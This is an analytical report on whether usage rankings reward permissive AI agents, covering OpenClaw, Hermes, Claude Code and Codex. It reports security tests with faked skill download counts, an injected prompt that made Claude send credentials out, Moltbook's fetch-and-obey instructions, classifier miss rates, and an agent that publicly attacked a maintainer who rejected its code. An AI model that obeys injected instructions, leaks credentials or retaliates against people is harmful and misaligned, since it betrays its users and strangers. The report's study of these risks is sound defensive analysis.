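### Why two agents can't settle the question

OpenClaw and Hermes differ in age, memory, reliability and publicity as well as in their limits, and the lead has changed only once. If limits had no effect, the more closely supervised agent would still come out ahead about half the time. The case is also almost no evidence about sandboxes, because neither agent has one on by default. An agent without a default sandbox held first place among personal agents throughout 2026, but if most personal agents ship without one, the leader probably would too, whatever people were choosing for.

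Comparing one agent before and after a change to its defaults would be a better test than comparing two rivals, because most of the agent's other features would stay the same. OpenClaw may offer such a case. Users complained when its developers tightened the limits on which files the agent could reach, according to GitHub's interviews with the maintainers. Steinberger said it was hard to balance convenience against a default that is safe enough. The complaints don't show whether users left, since people who complain often stay. A researcher could find the release that tightened the limits and check how many existing users kept using OpenClaw over the following weeks, with Hermes's figures for the same dates as a comparison.

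## Do rankings and showcases cause adoption, or only record it?

Hermes Agent kept growing for months after it took first place on OpenRouter's app list in May, but whatever put it there could also explain its later growth. *Culling the Herd* (Godinho de Matos et al., 2016) describes the same problem with online reviews. Ratings and product quality move together, so ordinary market data can rarely show the effect of the ratings themselves.

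Researchers have got around this by changing the ranking while leaving the product alone, either hiding popularity figures from some people or showing them false ones. Security researchers faked download counts twice in early 2026 on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry of skills.

### Two faked rankings on ClawHub

In January, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a skill that promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. He inflated its download count past 4,000, which took it to the top of the chart. The Stack reported that developers in seven countries then downloaded it before he stopped the experiment. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported that anyone who ran the skill saw a harmless message announcing a successful attack.

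MITRE (2026), a research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, reports that the skill had more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. By O'Reilly's own account, that was the faked count, so it does not show how many people were deceived.

The security company Silverfort ran a larger test in March, described in *Hijacking trust*. Its skill offered to schedule meetings and manage email in Outlook, but also sent the user's name and network domain to Silverfort. The researchers added thousands of false downloads, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. Over six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, and its users included people at several public companies. ClawHub's developers fixed the flaw that allowed the false downloads within 24 hours of learning about it.

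The 3,900 figure counts executions, so the number of people who installed the skill was probably much smaller. If each copy ran twice a day for all six days, 325 installations would produce that total. Neither demonstration had a comparison, such as an identical skill with an accurate count. A new skill from an unknown publisher would normally attract few users, so the faked counts very likely attracted some, but how many is unclear. ClawHub also places skills with more downloads higher in its search results, so people may have responded to the number, the position or both.

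Silverfort then asked an OpenClaw agent to find the best skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent recommended the test skill, citing its high score. ClawHub bases that score partly on downloads and partly on how well the skill's description matches the search. This was apparently a single trial, but if agents often choose this way, someone could spread a skill by faking its download count, without having to persuade any person to use it. An approval prompt before installation would help only a little. The accountant could refuse the skill, but if she looked it up first, she would see the same inflated count.

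### Experiments with visible popularity

The best controlled evidence on popularity figures comes from music. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly assigned visitors to see either the band and song names alone or the names along with how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

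The second group was divided into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times. They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs arranged randomly for each visitor, then with the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

Visible counts widened the gap between hits and flops in all eight worlds of both versions, and the gap was wider when the list was sorted. They also made success less predictable. For each song, the researchers took its share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. With eight worlds there are 28 pairs, so:

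*u* = (1/28) × Σ |share in world *j* − share in world *k*|

Some difference would arise by chance even if nobody looked at the counts. To measure that, the researchers repeatedly split the group without counts into two random halves and compared them. The worlds with visible counts differed from one another by significantly more than these halves did. The best songs, judged by their popularity among people who couldn't see the counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

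A later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), displayed the songs' popularity in inverted order in a similar market. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall than they otherwise would have.

That recovery is less reassuring for agents. A listener can tell within a few minutes that a supposed hit is dull. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a market can recover when enough people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, giving others a reason to follow. This could correct a false ranking of agents by speed or memory, which users notice, but it is much less likely to correct one that hides weak containment, which an ordinary user may never notice.

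Studies of real markets point in the same direction as the music experiments:

- Carare (2012), in *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand*, used daily data on the 100 best-selling apps in Apple's App Store to estimate how today's rank affects tomorrow's demand. People would pay about $4.50 more for an app in first place than for the same app without a rank. The effect fell steeply below the top few places but remained economically significant for the first fifty.
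- *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet* found that software downloads jumped or dropped when a product's download rank changed. User reviews had no effect on adoption of the most popular product.
- *Long Tail or Steep Tail?* reports a field experiment on a website listing wedding vendors. The most popular vendors became more popular when customers could easily see what earlier visitors had clicked on.

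The result on reviews is the most worrying of these for containment. If it holds for agents, a bad security review may deter people least from installing the most popular agent.

None of this means that rankings favour permissive agents in particular. A visible ranking amplifies any lead an agent already has, and in the music experiments much of a song's lead was luck. If luck also decides which agents get ahead early, rankings will help permissive and bounded agents about equally.

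### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub stars offer a test in a setting closer to AI agents, because people buy them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at around the same time. It found about 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories (code projects) with fake-star campaigns. Most of these promoted short-lived malware, and AI projects were among the most common of the rest.

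He and colleagues then tested whether fake stars attract real ones. They used monthly data and a statistical model that compares each repository with itself over time, so a lasting difference in quality between two projects can't produce the result. The model's estimates imply roughly the following changes in a repository's new real stars this month:

| Stars that doubled | If they were real | If they were fake |
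|---|---|---|
| Stars gained last month | +29% | +5% |
| Stars gained the month before | +11% | +2% |
| All earlier stars | +7% | −3% |

Real stars attract more real stars for months. Fake stars have about a fifth of that effect at first, and after two months they are associated with slightly slower growth. Popularity figures therefore seem to attract some attention by themselves, but a project that has only the figures doesn't keep it.

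Even this doesn't prove causation. He et al. suggest that an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that people lose interest in. The short-term gain could also have another cause, since a company that buys stars during a launch is probably advertising in other ways that month. Moreover, that gain is measured in stars, not installations.

### What would settle it for agents

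No published experiment seems to have changed an agent's place in a token ranking. OpenRouter could easily run one by showing its app list in random order to some visitors, then counting how many of them go on to use each agent. Hermes overtook OpenClaw on 10 May, which may also offer a rough test. It took first place with only a small lead in tokens, so a sudden rise in its growth just afterwards would suggest that first place attracts users. However, news sites covered the change, and their articles could have brought in users who never looked at the list.

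ClawHub may have accidentally created a better test of whether rankings cause adoption. Rotifer, which scans popular skills for risky code, reports that the first and third most downloaded skills disappeared from the registry's download data after ClawHub flagged them as suspicious. The second-ranked skill would then have moved up to first without any change to its code. If its downloads rose more than those of similar skills further down, its new position would be a likely reason. The comparison would have to exclude skills that do the same job as the two that disappeared, because those would gain users anyway.

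OpenClaw's rise suggests that exposure matters, whether or not rankings do. It had been available since November but took off only in late January, after a post on the technology forum Hacker News, according to *Agents Unleashed*. Its website had 2 million visitors within a few days. The software had improved since November and interest may already have been growing, so the post can't account for all of the rise. But two months of gradual improvement don't easily explain such a sudden change.

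### The agent that telephoned its owner

Much of that early attention went to stories about what OpenClaw had done. The best known came from Alex Finn, head of an AI content company, who said that his agent, "Henry", had phoned him one morning without being asked. By his account, Henry had got a phone number overnight from the communications company Twilio, connected itself to a voice service and waited for him to wake up. He posted a video of himself talking to the agent while it opened YouTube on his computer, and asked whether people could now call this artificial general intelligence. One commenter, quoted in NDTV's *Won't Stop Calling*, called it "automation + permissions + persistence".

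That reply fairly describes how such a call could happen. Hyperight's *OpenClaw’s Proactive AI Agents Are Messaging Humans and Organizing Themselves* explains that OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a loop that runs the model regularly even when the user hasn't typed anything. If the model then outputs the right tool calls, and the harness has internet access and a way to open an account, the agent can place a call without being asked to that day. It is not clear from these reports what Finn had told the agent beforehand or which accounts it could already use.

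The journalist Deni Ellis Béchard got the same result by asking for it. In *OpenClaw—what happens when AI stops chatting and starts doing* (2026), he describes telling his agent to set up whatever software it needed to make calls and to ring him when it was ready. His phone rang as he was finishing the article. Videos of the two calls would look much the same, so viewers have to take the owner's word that nobody asked the agent to call.

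The story works in large part because the agent acted unprompted. If the accountant's agent had first asked to open a phone account and she had clicked "allow", the software would have taken nearly the same steps, but viewers would have seen a person make the important decision and given the agent less credit. There would have been nothing to film if the agent had been unable to open accounts, or if a sandbox had stopped a harmful command overnight.

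People who collect examples also look for surprise. Kar, who runs a weekly list of OpenClaw projects, says he looks for "wait, you can do THAT?" moments. OpenClaw's official gallery, *Showcase*, advertises "real automation for booking, shopping, and support without waiting for an API". An API is an official interface through which one program uses another, and its owner can often issue a credential limited to a few functions. An agent that works through a website where its user is logged in can usually do anything there that the user can. The convenience advertised in the gallery therefore tends to come with wide authority for the agent.

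Still, a good demonstration doesn't always need much authority. In one of the gallery's examples, OpenClaw reviews a proposed code change and sends its user suggestions and a verdict on whether to accept it. This requires little more than permission to read the code and send a message. The phone call can be bounded too. McDonnell's *ClawdTalk* advertises a phone number for OpenClaw agents with which the agent "can only call and text you". Finn could have used such a number to make much the same video without giving the agent any means of calling his clients.

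### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site that showcases AI agents. Only agents may post, while people look on. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had an OpenClaw agent build it. In less than a week it had more than 1.5 million registered agents and 100,000 messages, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

The site was less busy than the number of registered agents suggests. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyses 122,438 posts from about the same time. Even if every post came from a different agent, more than nine in ten registered agents hadn't written one, though some may have commented. Attention was also uneven. The paper cites an earlier analysis in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes.

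Some posts effectively advertised wider access. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted one, with a headline about being given "hands", in which an agent described how its owner had given it remote control of his Android phone. Willison found much of this useful, but he worried about the site's joining instructions, which direct each agent to fetch a file from Moltbook every four hours or more and follow whatever it contains. Anyone who took over the site could send instructions to every agent still doing this.

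An agent that waits for approval before every web request would not suit such a routine, so the agents on Moltbook were probably more permissive than average. People who judged agents by what they saw there would then overestimate how permissive other people's agents are. Nobody seems to have measured the participants' permissions, and many owners may have joined only to watch. Moltbook drew attention to OpenClaw, but there are no figures on how many readers then installed it or copied a setup they had read about.

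### When failures go viral

Successes are more likely than failures to reach a showcase. OpenClaw's gallery asks users to submit projects by posting them on Discord or tagging OpenClaw on X, and few people would submit a case where their agent emailed the wrong client. Suppose that, among 1,000 people who give an agent wide access, 20 have a spectacular success and 20 have a serious mistake. If half of those with a success post about it and one in twenty of those with a mistake do, the public sees ten successes and one failure, although the two were equally common.

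Some failures, such as a quiet password leak, are never noticed even by the person they affect. Others become very public, usually because someone other than the owner reports them. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change submitted by an AI agent, and the agent then published an article attacking him. Shambaugh wrote about the incident, and Willison shared the story with his readers. Security researchers publicised other failures. MITRE records that in January one researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet and could read the credentials of connected services. *Agents Unleashed* reports that Moltbook exposed millions of the keys that programs use to log in to online services.

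Bad publicity did not visibly stop people starring OpenClaw. The Stack reported 83,000 stars in its article on O'Reilly's demonstration, and Béchard's article reported more than 116,000 only days later. Stars are a poor measure of backlash, though, because a scandal can make people curious enough to star a project. A story about an agent attacking a stranger may also impress some readers with what the software can do by itself. To be deterred from permissive agents by a showcase, people would have to see the failure and connect it with the agent's permissions. Shambaugh's case makes that connection fairly easy, since the owner could have required the agent to get approval before publishing.

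### Do builders respond to rank?

Developers clearly care about popularity figures, since some buy fake GitHub stars. He et al. note that startups do this partly because investors look at star counts. But a developer who can climb GitHub's rankings by buying a few hundred fake stars has no need to remove approval prompts from the product.

Neither the OpenClaw team nor the Nous Research team appears to have said publicly that it changed a default to improve its rank. Steinberger's comments in January suggest almost the opposite attitude. Answering criticism of OpenClaw's security, he called it a free hobby project meant to inspire people and said most non-technical people should not install it. O'Reilly told 404 Media that Steinberger responded to his findings immediately and began releasing fixes.

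Attention did lead to security work. On 7 February OpenClaw began working with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check the skills on ClawHub, and five days later it released fixes for more than 40 vulnerabilities, according to AI Era's *ClawHavoc*. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* (2026) reports that Steinberger has since named security as his main priority for the project. ClawHub now shows a risk audit beside a skill. Among other things, the audit checks for permissions that the skill's author failed to declare.

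Most of these measures protect OpenClaw from attackers without reducing what it may do by default on its owner's behalf. Fixing a flaw keeps strangers from taking over an agent, and scanning skills keeps out some malware. The sandbox was still off by default in late August, and the clearest example of a stricter default is the limit on file access that users complained about. Popularity therefore seems to have made OpenClaw more secure but not much more bounded.

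Rankings could favour permissive agents even if no builder responds to the rankings, provided that a permissive project already exists when people start paying attention. Saanya Ojha, a partner at Bain Capital, argued in January that Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI all know how to build something like OpenClaw, but don't release it because they would be liable for what it did. She wrote that OpenClaw "hands the liability back to the user". If she is right, large companies' caution left the most eye-catching demonstrations to a hobbyist with less to lose. Macquarie University gives other reasons for OpenClaw's popularity, including its memory, easy setup and availability through ordinary messaging apps. A more tightly bounded agent could offer all of those.

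If OpenClaw's developers cared about rank, its fall from second place in May to ninth in November gave them a reason to loosen its limits. Its release history for those months would show whether they did.

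## Do users and buyers reward fewer limits or more?

Even without leaderboards, people would have a reason to prefer agents that ask for approval less often, because answering prompts takes time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. With ordinary approval prompts, 720 of those actions would have waited for a person. At ten seconds each, answering them would take two hours, and the agent may sit idle for much longer before anyone notices it has stopped.

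But people who dislike permission prompts may not mind limits, since a sandbox confines an agent without interrupting anybody. In a company, the person responsible for an agent's mistakes is often not the one clicking "allow".

### How Claude Code users change with practice

The best data on how users handle approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's message until the agent stops.

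Anthropic's preferred reading is that people move to a better kind of supervision, watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, though another is that they stop supervising once the novelty wears off. In support, it reports that its own staff's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company's models and software also improved over those months, so these figures don't show that lighter supervision caused the better results.

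The reasons people gave for interrupting had little to do with danger. When Anthropic used its model to sort 500,000 interruptions, the most common purpose, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works much better for code, which the user can usually restore, than for an email that has already gone to the wrong client. In a later article, *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic concedes that this kind of supervision is fallible too. It depends on a technical and attentive user, and gets harder when one person runs several agents at once.

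The trend may not show people changing their habits, because the most frequent users may have wanted auto-approve from the start. The study covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, as Anthropic points out, so users who adjusted the setting to their taste could only move towards fewer prompts.

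More importantly for the claim about leaderboards, the study tracks a setting inside one product. Claude Code doubled its users between January and mid-February 2026 while asking for approval by default. Users tired of the prompts could switch them off, so they did not need to move to a more permissive rival. Permissive use can therefore spread without permissive agents gaining any users. Because these settings are private to each user, everyone who newly installs the agent starts with the prompts on.

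Very long turns were also rare. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early January, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, though that threshold had risen from under 25 minutes in late September.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. People often cite such numbers as proof of approval fatigue, the tendency of users to pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

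The approval rate can't by itself prove that users approve prompts without reading them. If 99 out of 100 prompts are for harmless commands, a perfectly careful reader approves 99% of them, and someone who never reads approves 100%. The rate also doesn't show that users want fewer limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on 18 interviews and 115 survey answers from software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a preference and suggests that it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with work.

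People's responses to dangerous commands are better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, where deleting a database would have done them no harm, so engineers on their own machines may well be more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, because everyone in the study faced the same conditions. But the fall doesn't measure fatigue alone if people who click quickly also get through more prompts.

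Claude Code users push back when the question seems worth their time. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about the approach rather than safety, but they show that the same people can read a proposal and refuse it.

The approval rate also bears on the two readings of the autonomy study. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so she has less need to interrupt. If a turn has three prompts, each with an independent 93% chance of approval, she refuses at least one in about 20% of turns (1 − 0.93³). At 97% approval, the figure is about 9%, the same as the experienced users' rate of interruption. A rise in interruptions therefore does not show that people stop the agent more often overall. They may be stopping it as often as before, or less often, but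 by interrupting it instead of refusing actions at the prompt.

Many users avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules covered every Python or Node program. A rule that broad effectively lets the agent run anything, even in manual approval mode. OpenAI found the same kind of rule among its own staff, and Trębacz and colleagues mention one configuration file that always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with all checks off.

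*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that auto-approval contributed to 80 of them. It describes users who accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports don't show how many people used auto-approval without trouble, so we can't tell from them how much it raises the risk.

A much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), hints at what users would choose if they had more options. Of its 16 participants, 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Yet 14 said they would let a model decide what to approve only if the task was low-stakes, and one wouldn't use such a feature at all. Sixteen people recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn can't represent users in general, but their answers are consistent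 with users being tired of prompts and still wanting protection from disasters.

### Fewer prompts without wider authority

Companies have tried two main ways to give users that. One is to run commands in a sandbox and ask the user only when the agent needs to go outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says the sandbox must limit both file and network access. Without network limits, an agent hijacked by a malicious message could send out anything it was allowed to read, and without file limits it could alter files elsewhere on the machine and escape. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also chose sandboxing over detailed lists of allowed commands. Its *Agent Sandboxing* lists fewer interactions per task as a benefit.

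The other way is automated review, in which a second model approves actions instead of the user. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely, but sends most other actions to a classifier. This model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

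Codex combines a sandbox with review by a second model. In the OpenAI sample, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox and needed no review. The second model reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three.

| Change | Reported effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | 84% fewer permission prompts | Anthropic |
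| Cursor's sandbox | Agents stop 40% less often | *An AI coding agent that can't run shell commands*, citing Cursor |
| Codex's automated review | About 200 times fewer stops for approval | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Nine times longer between interruptions | Anthropic |

Every figure in the table comes from the company selling the product, and the figures measure different things. The last one, from *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), amounts to less than nine times the work, because the gain depends on how long the agent used to wait for answers. An agent that works for *w* minutes and then waits *d* minutes for an answer is working for a share *w*/(*w* + *d*) of the time. With a one-minute wait, going from one minute of work to nine raises that share from 50% to 90%, or 1.8 times as much work. With a half-hour wait, the share rises from 3% to 23%,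 about sevenfold. So removing prompts adds most to the token totals of people who leave their agents alone, like the accountant with ten years of invoices.

The gain in finished work seems smaller. In companies that adopted auto mode, its users proposed about 25% more code changes, according to Anthropic, but the people who chose it may already have been more productive.

Automated review blocks some acceptable actions and misses some it should stop. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the humans blocked 13.6%. Willison accepts that this is better than constantly asking people for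 approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

These measures are not containment in the strict sense, as a network block is, because a reviewer can be wrong. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a step telling Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking actions against the user's wishes is little help when the user has pasted in the instructions, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would reliably stop such an attack.

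Sandboxes also take effort to maintain. Anthropic calls them safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring and some tasks break without network access. The 84% reduction applies to people who use a sandbox and doesn't measure how many will set one up. A sandbox that is on by default avoids this problem. Zed, another code editor, now sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools by default, and its default rules forbid network requests and changes outside the project. Thoughtworks' *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026), advice from a software consultancy, also treats sandboxing as a sensible default.

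In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. This removed most approval prompts in response to how people were behaving, and no ranking seems to have been involved. Whether the change made Claude Code more permissive depends on the user. Auto mode reviews actions less carefully than someone who read every prompt, but it adds a review for people who used to bypass the checks. It also suspends the very broad rules that let any Python program run.

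In the earlier example of 100 agents, selection against approval prompts made sandboxes rarer only if developers tended to drop the two together. Codex, Cursor and Zed instead use a sandbox to reduce the need for prompts, while OpenClaw leaves both its sandbox and its command approvals off by default. There is strong evidence that users select against prompts, but very little that they select against confinement they don't notice.

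### Restrictions on OpenClaw

Some organisations responded to OpenClaw's popularity by restricting its use. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report from February 2026 in which an unnamed Meta executive told his team to keep the agent off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Jason Grad, who runs the internet proxy company Massive, warned his 20 employees to avoid it on 26 January, before any of them had installed it. The president of Valere, a software firm, banned it the same week.

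Valere softened its position a week later, letting its research team test OpenClaw on an old computer. It then gave a team 60 days to find out whether the agent could be made safe enough. Its chief executive, Guy Pistone, said that whoever managed this for businesses would "definitely" have a winner. In other words, he wanted the product, but its lack of limits stood in the way.

In March, Chinese authorities sent notices warning government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to a Bloomberg story in ThePrint, *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026). Some notices banned it outright, even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others only required prior approval. On 11 March, Reuters said it was unclear how widely the ban applied. Tom's Hardware's *China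 bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database also published security guidelines.

But other parts of the same government were promoting OpenClaw. Several Chinese cities offered subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies building on it, and a district of Shenzhen used it to make an agent for civil servants. Tencent and other large companies had released their own versions with one-click installation.

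These restrictions had no obvious effect on OpenClaw's public figures. Its daily tokens on OpenRouter were still rising in early April, weeks after the Chinese notices and two months after the first company bans. Part of the reason is that a ban prevents future use, while a ranking counts only use that has happened. When Grad's employees followed his warning, for example, OpenClaw lost no tokens because none of them had started using it.

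An employer's ban on OpenClaw doesn't necessarily help a bounded rival either. Employees may get a better-contained agent, get no agent at all, or keep using OpenClaw at home.

### What companies ask for

At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, users and buyers wanted different things. Engineers hated monitoring approval prompts, but the company couldn't skip permissions for security and legal reasons, according to Vorwerck. Before auto mode existed, engineer Kai Zhou built a substitute that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. He later let an agent run in auto mode from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes waiting in the morning. At Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, the platform engineering manager stopped auto mode from approving emails and messages to other people.

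Vorwerck works for Anthropic and was writing about satisfied customers, so these accounts can't show how common such arrangements are. Vendors seem to expect demand for them, because they sell companies controls that override employees' choices. Administrators can fix Claude Code's permission mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the Codex reviewer, a customer's central policy takes precedence over an employee's settings.

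Operating systems are starting to supply limits as well. In June 2026, Microsoft released an early preview of Execution Containers, which let developers declare which files and network connections an agent may use and have Windows enforce those limits. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) presents this as a way for agents to do useful work without the full authority of the user's session. OpenClaw's Windows version runs inside these containers, and a connection to Microsoft's management tools is meant to let IT departments constrain agents on employees' machines, according to Microsoft (2026). Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* reports that OpenClaw's creator approached Microsoft first, which suggests that the creator of the most famous permissive agent saw something to gain from stronger limits. But a preview release is evidence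 of what Microsoft thinks companies will buy, which may differ from what they do buy.

OpenClaw itself now lists seven testable properties that a business harness should prove:

- It runs commands somewhere separate from its main credentials.
- It enforces its rules in code and doesn't rely on the model to obey.
- It checks who is giving it orders, and gives each person a limited role.
- It contains the damage when a credential fails.
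- It guards its stored data during upgrades.
- It records where its memories and actions came from.
- An independent organisation looks after the project.

The first two do most to limit a misbehaving agent. The others mainly concern who may command it and whether a company can maintain it and hold someone responsible. The last favours OpenClaw, which belongs to a non-profit foundation, over Hermes Agent, whose maker has venture investors. Still, the list is a reasonable guide to what a cautious buyer would ask.

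OpenClaw sells no separate business edition, so a hardened installation at a bank and an open one on a hobbyist's laptop differ only in configuration. According to the same page, people who run it for themselves don't need to do anything because the defaults are "tuned for you". This suggests that OpenClaw's developers believe individuals want fewer limits and companies want more.

However, companies don't always want more isolation. When Anthropic put its office agent, Claude Cowork, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), the isolation also blocked companies' monitoring software, and their security teams asked why. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring. A buyer who cares most about monitoring could reasonably choose the less isolated product.

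### Why company demand hardly shows in public rankings

Companies can buy Claude Code through an enterprise contract with Anthropic or through cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If Garner Health buys directly from Anthropic, all 550 of its employees could use the agent every day without raising the agent's rank on OpenRouter's list. A company that uses OpenRouter for its own internal agent has little reason to put that agent on the list.

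Uneven coverage of users could have a large effect on a ranking. For example, if companies and independent users account for equal amounts of agent use, and 80% of company use is bounded compared with 20% of independent use, then half of all use is bounded. But if OpenRouter handles one in 50 of the independent users' tokens and only one in 500 of the companies', only about a quarter of the use it counts is bounded. A developer studying the list would conclude that about three-quarters of the market wanted permissive agents.

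Those proportions are invented, but a bias in that direction is likely, because Kedrosky describes OpenRouter's customers as mostly developers and people eager to try new models. Individuals with flat-rate subscriptions also bypass OpenRouter, so the list mainly overrepresents independent developers who pay by the token. GitHub stars have a similar bias, since people can star a project that their employer has banned.

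The use that rankings miss may not all be bounded, either. Anthropic's February study also examined nearly a million tool calls from thousands of customers who build on its models directly. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. The company warns that its classifier often reported human involvement where there was none, so the 80% may be too high. The sample also counts tool calls, so agents that make more calls carry more weight. The study does suggest that some kind of limit is normal among developers who buy directly, but there is no comparable figure for OpenRouter's customers.

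In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team users but left enterprise and cloud customers to opt in, so that their administrators had time to review the change. This suggests that Anthropic sees companies as only slightly more cautious buyers, since it planned to make auto mode their default within about a month.

The simplest test would use data that Anthropic already collects. In June, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and Anthropic could publish that share separately for individual and enterprise plans. A much lower share among enterprises would confirm that the public rankings miss the most careful users. If the shares were about equal, adding the missing company traffic to the rankings would probably barely change how permissive the market looks.

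## What public measures of agent containment already exist?

A cautious buyer can't learn much about the limits on an agent from a usage ranking, but other public sources cover them. These sources draw on developers' disclosures, the agent's design, its behaviour in tests and past incidents.

### What developers disclose

The broadest source is the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and other academic researchers looked for 45 facts about each of 30 agents in public documents up to 31 December 2025. They found sandboxing or similar isolation documented for nine agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Eight of the 45 facts concern safety, and 135 of the 240 entries for those facts are empty.

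These counts measure disclosure as much as containment. The researchers didn't run the agents, so a company with a good but poorly documented sandbox looks the same as one with no sandbox. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four sent substantive comments. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Manus, a general-purpose agent, had information in just one, apparently the record of its security incidents.

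The Index doesn't rank agents or give them an overall score. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, it describes the most capable version a customer could easily set up, which may be much more permissive than the default. It also leaves out OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, the two agents that have led the usage rankings for personal agents. OpenClaw was only weeks old at the cutoff, and Hermes Agent didn't exist yet. The AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition in June 2026, and there is no sign of a successor.

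### Levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed the five-level scale that the Index uses. They illustrate it with a hypothetical agent that has the same tools and gets the same request at every level, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
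| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and does part of the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks the user which topics to explore |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch the log or switch it off |

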